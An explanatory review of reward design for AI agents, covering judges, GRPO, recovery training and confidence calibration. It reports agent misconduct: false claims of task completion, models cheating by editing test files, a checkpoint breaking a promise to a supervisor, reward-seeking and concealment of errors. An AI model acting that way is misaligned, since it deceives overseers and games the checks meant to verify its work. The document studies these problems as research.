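Some facts never appear on screen. One agent in CUARewardBench compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, as requested, but no screenshot showed the file size. A short script could have checked the size, so it makes sense to use a verifier for the parts of a task that a program can test and a judge for the rest.

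In simpler environments, a reward model can score trajectories from the actions alone. Removing all observations from AgentRM's input lowered its average score only from 61.5 to 61.2, although its score on SciWorld fell from 50.1 to 43.4. A text-game command such as "put the clean mug in the cabinet" describes most of what happened, unlike a click at a pair of screen coordinates.

Extra text can also mislead a judge, because it includes the agent's own account of its work. The agent in the Sweetgreen run, for example, reported that the task was complete. Hu and colleagues instruct the judge in their prompt to disregard any claim in the final message unless a screenshot, action or tool output supports it.

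### Scoring runs or scoring steps

Whole-run labels are cheaper to collect because each run needs only one. Even so, each AgentHorizon recording took about seven hours of human work to make and check, and the three strongest judges that used tools cost between 40 and 66 cents per run.

Labelling every step would require about 120 decisions for a typical AgentHorizon recording. The Youtu-Agent Team define a good step as one that makes eventual success more likely:

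$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{after the step}) > P(\text{success} \mid \text{before the step})$$

A bad step makes success less likely, while a redundant step doesn't affect it. The annotators largely left out redundant steps, which were hard to identify reliably, and labelled only steps that strongly affected the outcome. They also favoured deceptive steps, such as a harmful click that looked sensible. This selection may partly explain why GLM-4.5V scored only 67.9% on steps but 82.0% on whole runs. A similar three-vote ensemble was unanimous on fewer than half of the 346 step cases.

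Tree search can replace human step labels, at the cost of running the agent many times. Xia and colleagues also tried a cheaper method that needs only the final reward of each run. They trained a model on 16 complete runs per task and took the score of each step from the change in its probability:

$$\text{score}_t = \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{after}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

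Here $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ are the model before and after this training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. An action that training made more probable gets a positive score. Choosing the best of five runs this way gave an average of 54.7, well below the 61.5 from tree search.

The two kinds of score also fail in different ways. A whole-run score gives full credit to an agent that reaches the right answer by luck, and none for 50 good steps before a fatal mistake. A step scorer can give every action a high score in a run that never sends the email the user asked for, because no single action is wrong.

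Step scorers also tend to miss mistakes whose effects appear later. When GLM-4.5V was given only the part of the run up to the step being scored, it identified 44.5% of the bad steps. With a different prompt that included the entire run, it identified 67.7%, but it also rejected more of the good steps, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

Accurate step scores would have a clear advantage for training recovery, because they would penalise the mistake and reward the repair even if the run later failed for another reason. But the scorer has to detect the mistake, which is hard when it becomes apparent only many steps later.

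## Reinforcement learning from whole-run rewards

Most reinforcement learning for agents uses one score for the whole run because reliable scores for individual steps are hard to get. With a whole-run score, nobody has to find the mistake or write the repair, but training can reinforce a repair only if the agent happens to find one itself.

### Comparing runs of the same task

The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. It works as follows:

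1. The agent attempts one task $G$ times.
2. A verifier or judge gives each run a reward $R_i$.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average to get the run's advantage.
4. Training makes the agent's tokens more probable in runs with a positive advantage and less probable in runs with a negative one.

The advantage of run $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G) + \delta}$$

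where std is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Runs with the rarer outcome always get advantages that are larger in magnitude. If 2 of 16 runs succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. Each success has an advantage of $0.875 / 0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each failure has $-0.125 / 0.331 \approx -0.38$. If 14 runs succeed instead, each success has an advantage of +0.38 and each failure has −2.65.

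Training then increases the following quantity, averaged over the tokens that the agent wrote:

$$\min\left\{\rho_t \hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right\}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is a token, $h_t$ is everything before it, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's probability under the updated model to its probability when the agent produced the run. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a token in a successful run more probable stops increasing the objective once its probability has risen by 20%. This limit stops a few lucky runs from changing the model too much at once.

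GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage. If an agent opens the wrong tax return, closes it and then succeeds, training reinforces the wrong click as strongly as the repair. Loss masking prevents this in SFT, but GRPO relies on averaging over many runs. Runs with the wrong click should fail more often, so the click becomes less likely over time. But if the agent almost always repairs the mistake, the reward does little to discourage it.

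When all 16 runs in a group fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. If each run has a 20% chance of success, 3% of groups fail completely. That share rises to 44% when the chance is 5%, and to 85% when it is 1%. The CUA-Recovery results suggest that recovery tasks are often this hard.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning improves

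A whole-run reward isn't specific to recovery, but training on it seems to improve recovery. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning, mainly with GRPO. They collected 191 histories containing failed tool calls from BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, about half from the trained model's runs and the rest from the base model's.

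Both models then took one action from each history. The trained model corrected the failed call in 41.4% of cases (about 79), compared with 27.2% (about 52) for the base model. Because the histories were identical, the difference can't be due to the trained model having made mistakes that were easier to correct.

Zhu and colleagues also let the models continue to the end of the task after an injected error. In FrozenLake, where an agent finds its way across a grid, they inserted a move that took the agent further from the goal. The trained model reached the goal in 51.3% of cases, compared with 38.6% for the base model. In DeepCoder-MT, an agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises the program. After another model had damaged it, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

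Training made the agent better at choosing actions after an error, but not in general. After an injected error, the trained model chose the better next action in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT states. At ordinary states, drawn equally from both models' runs, the shares were 42.8% and 46.8%. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions, measured on a fixed set of states, fell by 0.097.

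The decline may be a sensible response to the reward. An agent with ten submissions loses nothing by sending a rough draft and learning from the test results. But this habit hurts when the agent has few turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved in at least one of eight attempts, at a quarter of the usual turn limit and at the full limit.

| Benchmark | Turns allowed | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
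|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Quarter | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| FrozenLake | All 70 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | Quarter | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | All 10 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL | Quarter | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 |
| BFCL | All 24 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | Quarter | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
| InterCode-SQL | All 10 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

With a quarter of the turns, agents trained with ordinary GRPO did worse than untrained agents on all four benchmarks. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible within so few turns, but an agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL task with a single submission.

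BudgetMix, Zhu and colleagues' remedy, draws a different turn limit for each group during training, from 10% to 100% of the usual number. The prompt includes the number of turns remaining, and a run that uses them all without succeeding scores zero. The agent may no longer have time for repairs, so its early actions matter more. BudgetMix prevented the reversal at short limits without hurting results at the full limit, and the quality of single actions held steady or rose slightly.

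A turn limit discourages slow repairs, but it doesn't make an agent careful about actions it can't undo. An agent that has learned to try something and fix it later could still order the nine trophies on its first turn, so the reward would need to penalise the order itself.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training helps the agent string ordinary actions together more reliably. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the base model gave the trained model's individual actions broadly similar probabilities to its own actions. The trained model gave its entire successful runs a far higher probability than the base model did. This second finding is weak evidence, since a model normally gives its own output a higher probability than another model does.

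### Trying again from a failed call

Ordinary GRPO uses only the low score from a failed run. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the failed run as the start of a new training exercise. Its training data consists of 630 single decisions taken from longer tool-use conversations, so the method trains the model to repair one wrong call at a time.

The agent first makes eight attempts at a decision, and the usual GRPO update follows. The reward combines correct format, agreement with a reference call and suitable length. Any attempt with a formatting error or an imperfect match then goes through these steps:

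1. A program writes an error message if the format is wrong. Otherwise a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, called the error simulator, writes one after comparing the attempt with the correct call.
2. The software adds the failed call and the message to the conversation and stores the result.
3. Training takes the most recent stored failures first, and the agent makes a new group of attempts from each.
4. GRPO compares the attempts within that group.

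The message makes success more likely, so fewer groups fail completely. Using the newest failures keeps the exercises close to the agent's current mistakes, while a fixed collection of errors goes out of date as the agent improves.

On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. Compared with ordinary GRPO, Fission-GRPO increased recovery after an error by an average of 5.7 percentage points and success without any error by 1.75 points. Extra computation doesn't explain the advantage, because Fission-GRPO still led by 46.75% to 41.75% when Zhang and colleagues gave both methods 432 updates of equal size.

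The error messages account for part of the gain. A generic message telling the agent to check its format, function name and parameters gave a score of 44.00%, only 1.25 points above ordinary GRPO, whose score ranged from 41.75% to 43.75% depending on the number of updates. The detailed messages added another 2.75 points.

Some of those messages may be too helpful. Two annotators judged that 96% of a sample of 100 didn't reveal the correct call, but Zhang and colleagues' example of an acceptable message says that a status parameter "expects value OPEN", which reveals the correct value for that parameter. The simulator is absent when the agent is in use, and a valid call with the wrong value often produces no error message. Fission-GRPO teaches an agent to act on a diagnosis, which is useful when a tool supplies one, but it gives little practice in noticing a mistake when there is no error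 message.

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with tool failures. In each group, most runs use a normal environment, while the rest have faults injected into the tools' replies. The faults resemble 24,510 real error messages the researchers logged while running agents on nine public benchmarks. Each run's reward is compared with the average for the whole group, so an agent that meets a fault is judged against runs that had none, and part of its low advantage is due to bad luck.

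Dong and colleagues add a training signal that doesn't depend on the group's rewards. They prepare recovery advice for each environment by comparing successful and failed runs. After a run, the model recomputes the probabilities of its own tokens with this advice in the prompt, and training favours the tokens that the advice makes more probable. The agent can therefore learn even from a group in which every run fails. After SFT and this reinforcement learning, an agent built on Qwen3-8B averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks and scored 29.1 on AgentNoiseBench, which tests agents under noisy conditions.

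### ReTerm: starting again from the agent's own failures

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a command-line agent to continue from its own failed runs. A failed run can leave behind broken files, changed settings and running programs, so they saved the state of the whole virtual machine along with the history. They saved it before the verifier ran, which kept the verifier's changes out of the recovery task.

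The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, first attempted a large set of terminal tasks. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from the saved failed attempts. It was told that each attempt had failed but not which tests had failed. A detailed prompt instructed it to inspect what the earlier attempt had left behind, reread the task, work out the cause of the failure and write a new test before making further changes.

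Xie and colleagues kept a recovery only if it passed the verifier, used valid tool calls, obeyed the task's explicit rules and avoided pointless loops. This left about 10,000 recoveries. The researchers used 6,000 for SFT and took 4,000 tasks from the rest for reinforcement learning.

For SFT, ReTerm removed the detailed instructions but kept a short note that the agent's previous attempt had failed and the environment had not been reset. As in ReRail, the loss covered only the continuation. But ReRail's student gets no warning, whereas ReTerm's agent learns to diagnose and repair a failure it already knows about.

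The reinforcement learning stage, ReTerm-GRPO, starts from the SFT model and uses failures that the agent produces during training:

1. The agent attempts each of eight ordinary tasks 16 times.
2. From every group that contains a failure, the software saves one failed run, including the state of the machine.
3. The saved failures join the front of a queue. When the queue is full, the oldest ones drop out.
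4. The agent makes 16 separate attempts to recover from each of two failures in the queue, starting with the newest.
5. GRPO calculates advantages separately within each of the ten groups, and one update uses all 160 runs.

The verifier's reward for a recovery depends only on whether the task is complete at the end. The algorithm compares attempts from the same failure state because some failures are much easier to repair than others. Otherwise, an agent could look skilled merely because it had started from an easy one.

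The queue provides recovery tasks when an update produces few failures. Such updates must be rare, because a group produces no recovery task only if all 16 runs succeed, and two new failures per update are enough. It is probably more important that the failures are recent.

The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, were as follows:

| Training | Score (%) | Approximate tasks solved |
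|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.2 | 18 |
| SFT on recoveries | 25.8 | 23 |
| Standard GRPO in place of ReTerm-GRPO | 28.0 | 25 |
| SFT on recoveries, then ReTerm-GRPO | 34.8 | 31 |

The gain from the whole procedure is convincing because the finished agent also improved from 45.2% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, solving 66 more issues. The evidence that practising recovery beats standard GRPO is weaker, because the difference is only about six tasks on a benchmark where a single score near 30% has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

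It is also unclear how much of the SFT gain comes from recovery, because the ablation doesn't include a model trained on the same amount of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ordinary successes. Any examples from a stronger model might have helped. Slinko and colleagues found that even unmasked failures greatly improved their student. ReTerm's agent also solved 28 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, up from 22 for the base model. Those problems involve no environment to repair, so the training evidently improved more than recovery.

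Xie and colleagues tried to measure recovery within ordinary runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They used a language model, followed by a manual check, to judge whether agents recovered from five kinds of error: planning, tool use, implementation, verification and resource management. The agent trained with ReTerm-GRPO recovered more often than the base model and the standard GRPO agent in every category. But its recovery rate was at most 32% in all categories except tool use, where errors often appear directly in the terminal output.

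Unlike Zhu and colleagues' comparison of failed tool calls, these rates don't come from identical histories, so a better agent may face harder errors. The test also measures something broader than the training exercise, because nobody tells the agent partway through a test run that it has failed. Even so, some of the diagnostic habits seem to have carried over.

### Rewarding a grader's mistakes

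GRPO reinforces whatever earns a higher score, including whatever fools the grader. Suppose all 16 runs in a group fail but a judge mistakenly accepts one. The group would have no effect if the scores were accurate, but the mistake gives the accepted run an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx +3.87$, the largest that a group of 16 yes-or-no scores can produce.

Such mistakes would be common on difficult tasks. GPT 5.5, the best judge on AgentHorizon's hard cases, accepted 10% of failures. If errors were independent, a judge with that error rate would accept at least one run in 81% of groups where every run had failed. Everything the agent learned from those groups would come from the judge's errors.

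A judge's random errors would partly cancel out, but a judge that reliably overlooks a certain kind of failure will reinforce it repeatedly. A trait can also spread without being rewarded directly. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small policy with GRPO and gave its actions a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. Confident final messages could spread in the same way if they tend to accompany accepted runs, even if the judge ignores them.

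Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures, so that researchers can identify which parts of training make an unwanted trait more common.

### Measuring reward-seeking

A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves just like one that follows their intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs affect its behaviour.

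The method gives the grader and another party, such as users, opposite preferences:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, graders reward one style of Python code while users prefer another.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on the documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the preferences are swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the first style.

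If the grader $G$ prefers style $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite, $\neg f$, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is 40 percentage points for a model that uses the style in 70% of programs when the grader prefers it and 30% when the other party does. The second party matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers put the beliefs into the model's weights rather than its prompt because a capable model might distrust an odd claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test.

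Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any belief about what somebody wanted.

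The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also tests honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without it. The documents describe either a grader that rewards completion and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

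The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion didn't make the model less honest. The model did become much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues validated the measure on models whose goals they knew. They trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tested two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, with unit tests as the reward. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures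 were 15 and 2.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Reward-seeking clearly increased in two of the four main coding evaluations, but results were mixed in the other two. Fine-tuning on the documents could also have changed the model in unintended ways, although the researchers controlled for several alternative explanations.

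*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment that did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and one person ran it during a training course. The result may mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

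The honesty test resembles the situation an agent faces after a mistake it can't undo. An agent that has emailed an invented deadline to a colleague can report the error or say nothing. If the reward depends only on completing the task, the agent earns nothing by reporting the error, but earns the full reward if it stays silent and the judge misses the error. Training on that reward can teach the agent to conceal failures, unless the reward also gives credit for admitting them or for stating its confidence honestly.

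## Training agents to know when they are failing

To reward honest confidence, researchers must score an agent's stated probability of success against a run that either succeeds or fails. Earlier reinforcement learning methods scored confidence against whether a single answer or the current step was correct. Hathidara scores it against the result of the whole run, so the probability stated at each step should match how often such runs eventually succeed.

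### Scoring a stated probability

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap directly. Researchers sort the $n$ predictions into bins by stated confidence, usually ten of them, and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $Y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

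$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

Suppose an agent always reports 80% confidence in success but succeeds half the time. Its ECE is 0.30. Its squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ on each success and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ on each failure, so its Brier score is the average, 0.34. If it always reported 50% instead, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.25.

That second agent is calibrated, but it still can't tell a good run from a bad one. Another agent might predict a 90% chance of success on half of its runs and 10% on the rest, and succeed at those rates. It also succeeds half the time overall and has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.09. Unlike ECE, the Brier score therefore rewards distinguishing good runs from bad ones.

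A third metric, AUROC, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An agent that said 99% before every success and 98% before every failure would have a perfect AUROC but poor calibration.

Multiplying each step's chance of being right can give the wrong chance of completing the whole task, because the steps may not be independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example in which one coin toss decides both steps of a task. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. Multiplying also assumes that no later step can repair a failed one, while recovery training tries to teach agents to make such repairs.

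### What the reward has to contain

A training reward can be one minus the squared error. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward for stating $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(c-Y)^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it disappears when $c = p$. Stating the true probability therefore gives the best average score, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. Absolute error isn't proper. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an average error of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30, so an agent trained on absolute error would learn to exaggerate.

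A reward for task success alone has an expected value of $p$ whatever confidence the agent states. In one of Hathidara's control experiments, which rewarded only task success and correct formatting, the agent's ECE barely changed, from 0.419 to 0.429.

Rewarding confidence alone has a different problem, since an agent can earn full marks by failing every time and saying 0%. With a weight of $a$ on success and $b$ on the confidence score, an honest agent expects

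$$a\,p + b\,\bigl(1 - p(1-p)\bigr)$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1, an agent with a 20% chance of success expects a reward of 0.94, while one that is certain to fail expects 1. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) concludes that $a$, the weight on correctness, must be larger than $b$. Otherwise, an agent facing a hard task can gain by making failure certain.

### Predicting success from the record of a run

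Holistic Trajectory Calibration, published in January 2026, leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate predictor:

1. The software records the log-probability that the model gave to each token it wrote.
2. It summarises these values in 48 features. They describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and the general shape of the run, such as its length.
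3. A judge labels each run as a success or failure.
4. The researchers fit a logistic regression to the labelled runs.

The predicted chance of success is

$$C = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

where $x$ holds the features, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the pairwise reward model. One version, HTC-Reduced, penalises the weights in a way that sets many of them to zero. With so few parameters, the predictor can learn from a few hundred runs. On 100 to 400 runs of one benchmark, it had lower and more consistent errors than neural networks trained on the same data.

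Zhang and colleagues tested it on eight question-answering and tool-use benchmarks, with agents running on six models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a sample. The table covers SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (very hard expert questions). The middle row uses the average token probability at the last step, after a standard one-parameter correction.

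| Method | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | HLE ECE | HLE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last-step probability, corrected | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC-Reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA, the simple correction removed nearly as much calibration error as HTC, whose advantage was in ranking. On HLE, by contrast, HTC sharply reduced ECE but barely improved ranking, so it probably learned mainly that success on HLE is rare. Its Brier score there was 0.090, the same as a constant guess of 10% would get if 10% of runs succeeded.

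The strongest single feature usually described the first or last step of the run. A signal from the last step can keep a wrong answer from reaching the user, but it comes too late to prevent the agent's earlier actions, such as emailing a colleague.

### Moving the predictor to new tasks

A predictor fitted to SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.070, compared with 0.082 for a predictor fitted to HotpotQA itself. It did badly on GPQA, where its ECE was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a predictor fitted to GPQA.

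A predictor trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE, compared with 0.031 for one trained directly on HLE, but AUROC was 0.645 in one case and 0.644 in the other. The transferred predictor therefore ranked runs just as well, and only its estimate of how often they succeed was wrong. A small labelled sample from the new task might be enough to correct that estimate, but it would have to include some successes.

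Zhang and colleagues also fitted one general predictor to seven benchmarks and tested it on an eighth, GAIA, where agents use tools to answer open-ended requests. The general predictor had the best ECE, 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a predictor fitted to GAIA. But the GAIA predictor had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647). Always predicting a 50% chance of success gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the general predictor adds little on such tasks.

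### Training the agent to state its own chances

Hathidara's method, published in October 2026, changes the agent itself. At each step the agent writes an action and then a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the run will succeed. GRPO already compares several attempts at the same task, so their results can serve as labels at no extra cost. Each step gets the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = (Y_i - \bar{Y}) + (r_{i,t} - \bar{r})$$

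where $Y_i$ is the result of attempt $i$, $r_{i,t}$ is a reward for the confidence at step $t$, and the bars denote group averages. In the basic version,

$$r_{i,t} = 1 - (c_{i,t} - Y_i)^2 + 0.1 \cdot 4c_{i,t}(1-c_{i,t}) + 0.2\,e_{i,t}$$

The last term rewards correct formatting: $e_{i,t}$ is 1 when the agent states its confidence in the required form. If all attempts fail, the first part of the advantage is zero, but the confidence rewards still differ. Training can therefore lower the agent's confidence on tasks where ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal.

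The middle term keeps confidence away from 0 and 1 but makes the rule improper. The best confidence to state becomes $(p + 0.2)/1.4$, so an agent with a 5% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by stating about 18%. A variant replaces this term with one that rewards the agent for stating a confidence that differs from the group's average. Another change, called balancing, gives successes and failures equal total weight within a group.

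The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the main test was the household simulation ALFWorld, with six attempts per task. The last two columns cover the first three steps of each run.

| Training | Tasks completed (%) | ECE, all steps | Brier, all steps | Early AUROC | Success in most confident 10% of early steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 0.419 | 0.250 | 0.689 | 49.3 |
| Success and format only | 18.8 | 0.429 | 0.253 | 0.708 | 46.5 |
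| Brier, middle term | 19.4 | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.761 | 56.1 |
| Balanced Brier, middle term | 19.7 | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.765 | 60.9 |
| Brier, variant term | 18.9 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.790 | 63.5 |
| Balanced Brier, variant term | 20.3 | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.737 | 65.7 |

The two versions with the middle term ended with about twice the calibration error of the other two, as expected from the distortion. But each version had only one training run, and Hathidara didn't test the Brier reward online without an added term.

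Hathidara acknowledges that much of the large drop in ECE and Brier score comes from learning the base rate. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and an agent that always predicted a 5.7% chance of success would have a Brier score of about 0.054. The early AUROC and the final column are better evidence that the agent learned to distinguish between cases.

### Confidence that tracks the step number

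Run length also confounds evaluation, because successful agents stop early and a high step number therefore predicts failure on its own. Hathidara first trained agents on recorded runs, which raised AUROC over all steps from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in the text game TextWorld, and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop. But a predictor that used only step number and output length scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the trained agent in the first two environments. After statistically removing these two factors, Hathidara still found a signal, with AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811.

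*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found a similar problem in a Qwen2.5-32B agent that had no confidence training. The agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions and stated its chance of success at each step. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.591 and a calibration error of 0.125. A baseline that used only the step number had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.562, but a much smaller calibration error, 0.046.

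In the offline WebShop tests, the choice of scoring rule hardly affected AUROC. Training with any of six confidence rewards gave an AUROC between 0.820 and 0.882, compared with 0.559 without one. Absolute error, one of the six, scored 0.839, but this doesn't show that it is safe to use, because AUROC doesn't measure whether confidence is exaggerated.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent's confidence can be informative because the agent can tell which tasks are harder, or because it can tell that the current attempt is going badly. The second ability matters more for recovery. Knowing that desktop tasks often fail wouldn't have helped the Sweetgreen agent notice that its order history had never opened.

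Hathidara separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training didn't improve the agent's ability to tell these attempts apart. Over the first three steps, the untrained agent's AUROC was 0.606 and the trained versions ranged from 0.585 to 0.661, with no clear gain on the tasks they shared. No trained version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. Training did improve the ranking of tasks, which now appeared from the first step. In a small check before training, the agent at its most deterministic setting had given exactly 50% at the first step on all 64 tasks.

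Results were more hopeful in TextWorld, where AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, though there was no gain over the whole run. In WebShop, the agent succeeded too rarely in live tests for a useful comparison. A 14-billion-parameter agent trained in ALFWorld improved from 0.697 to 0.729 on the measure that combines both abilities.

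Users would likely use this kind of confidence for triage, giving the tasks with the lowest confidence to a person before the agent starts. However, Hathidara found that training did not clearly improve the choice of whole tasks, since the untrained agent already ranked them fairly well.

### When to continue, ask or stop

Suppose that success is worth $G$, failure costs $L$, and stopping now is worth $S$. An agent with a chance $p$ of success should continue if

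$$p\,G - (1-p)\,L > S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{S+L}{G+L}$$

If a correct flight booking scores 10, a wrong one scores −40 and stopping scores 0, the agent should book only if its chance of getting it right is above 80%. For a draft that the user will check anyway, success might still score 10 and failure only −1, so a 10% chance is enough. Calibration matters because the agent compares its stated confidence with the threshold. An agent that reports 85% confidence but succeeds half the time would make the booking and lose 15 points on average.

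Whether an agent should ask for help depends on the helper's ability as well as its own. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes the standard rule, under which the agent hands over a task when its expected loss exceeds the helper's expected loss plus any loss from asking. An agent with only a 40% chance of success should therefore keep going if the helper would do no better. The user can resolve an ambiguous request, but a missing fact may call for a search instead.

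The same survey points out that the risk of failure isn't enough to make this decision. Take the agent that invented a project deadline and emailed it to a colleague. Its chance of success might have been equally low just before and just after it sent the email, but stopping before would have prevented the harm. The relevant quantity is the difference an intervention makes from history $h_t$, where $U$ is the value of the final outcome:

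$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervene}, h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

Confidence estimates don't measure this directly. They would have to be combined with some knowledge of which actions can still be undone.

### Rewards for abstaining

Researchers can also assign a reward to abstaining. A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the agent answers correctly with probability $p$, attempting the task has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so the agent should abstain when $p$ is below 50%.

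Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, strengthened this signal by looking at the other attempts in the same GRPO group. If $n_c$ of them were correct and $n_w$ were wrong, the method estimates the chance of success as $\hat{p} = n_c/(n_c+n_w)$ and changes the advantage of each abstention:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{abstain}} \leftarrow \hat{A}_{\text{abstain}} + (1 - 2\hat{p})$$

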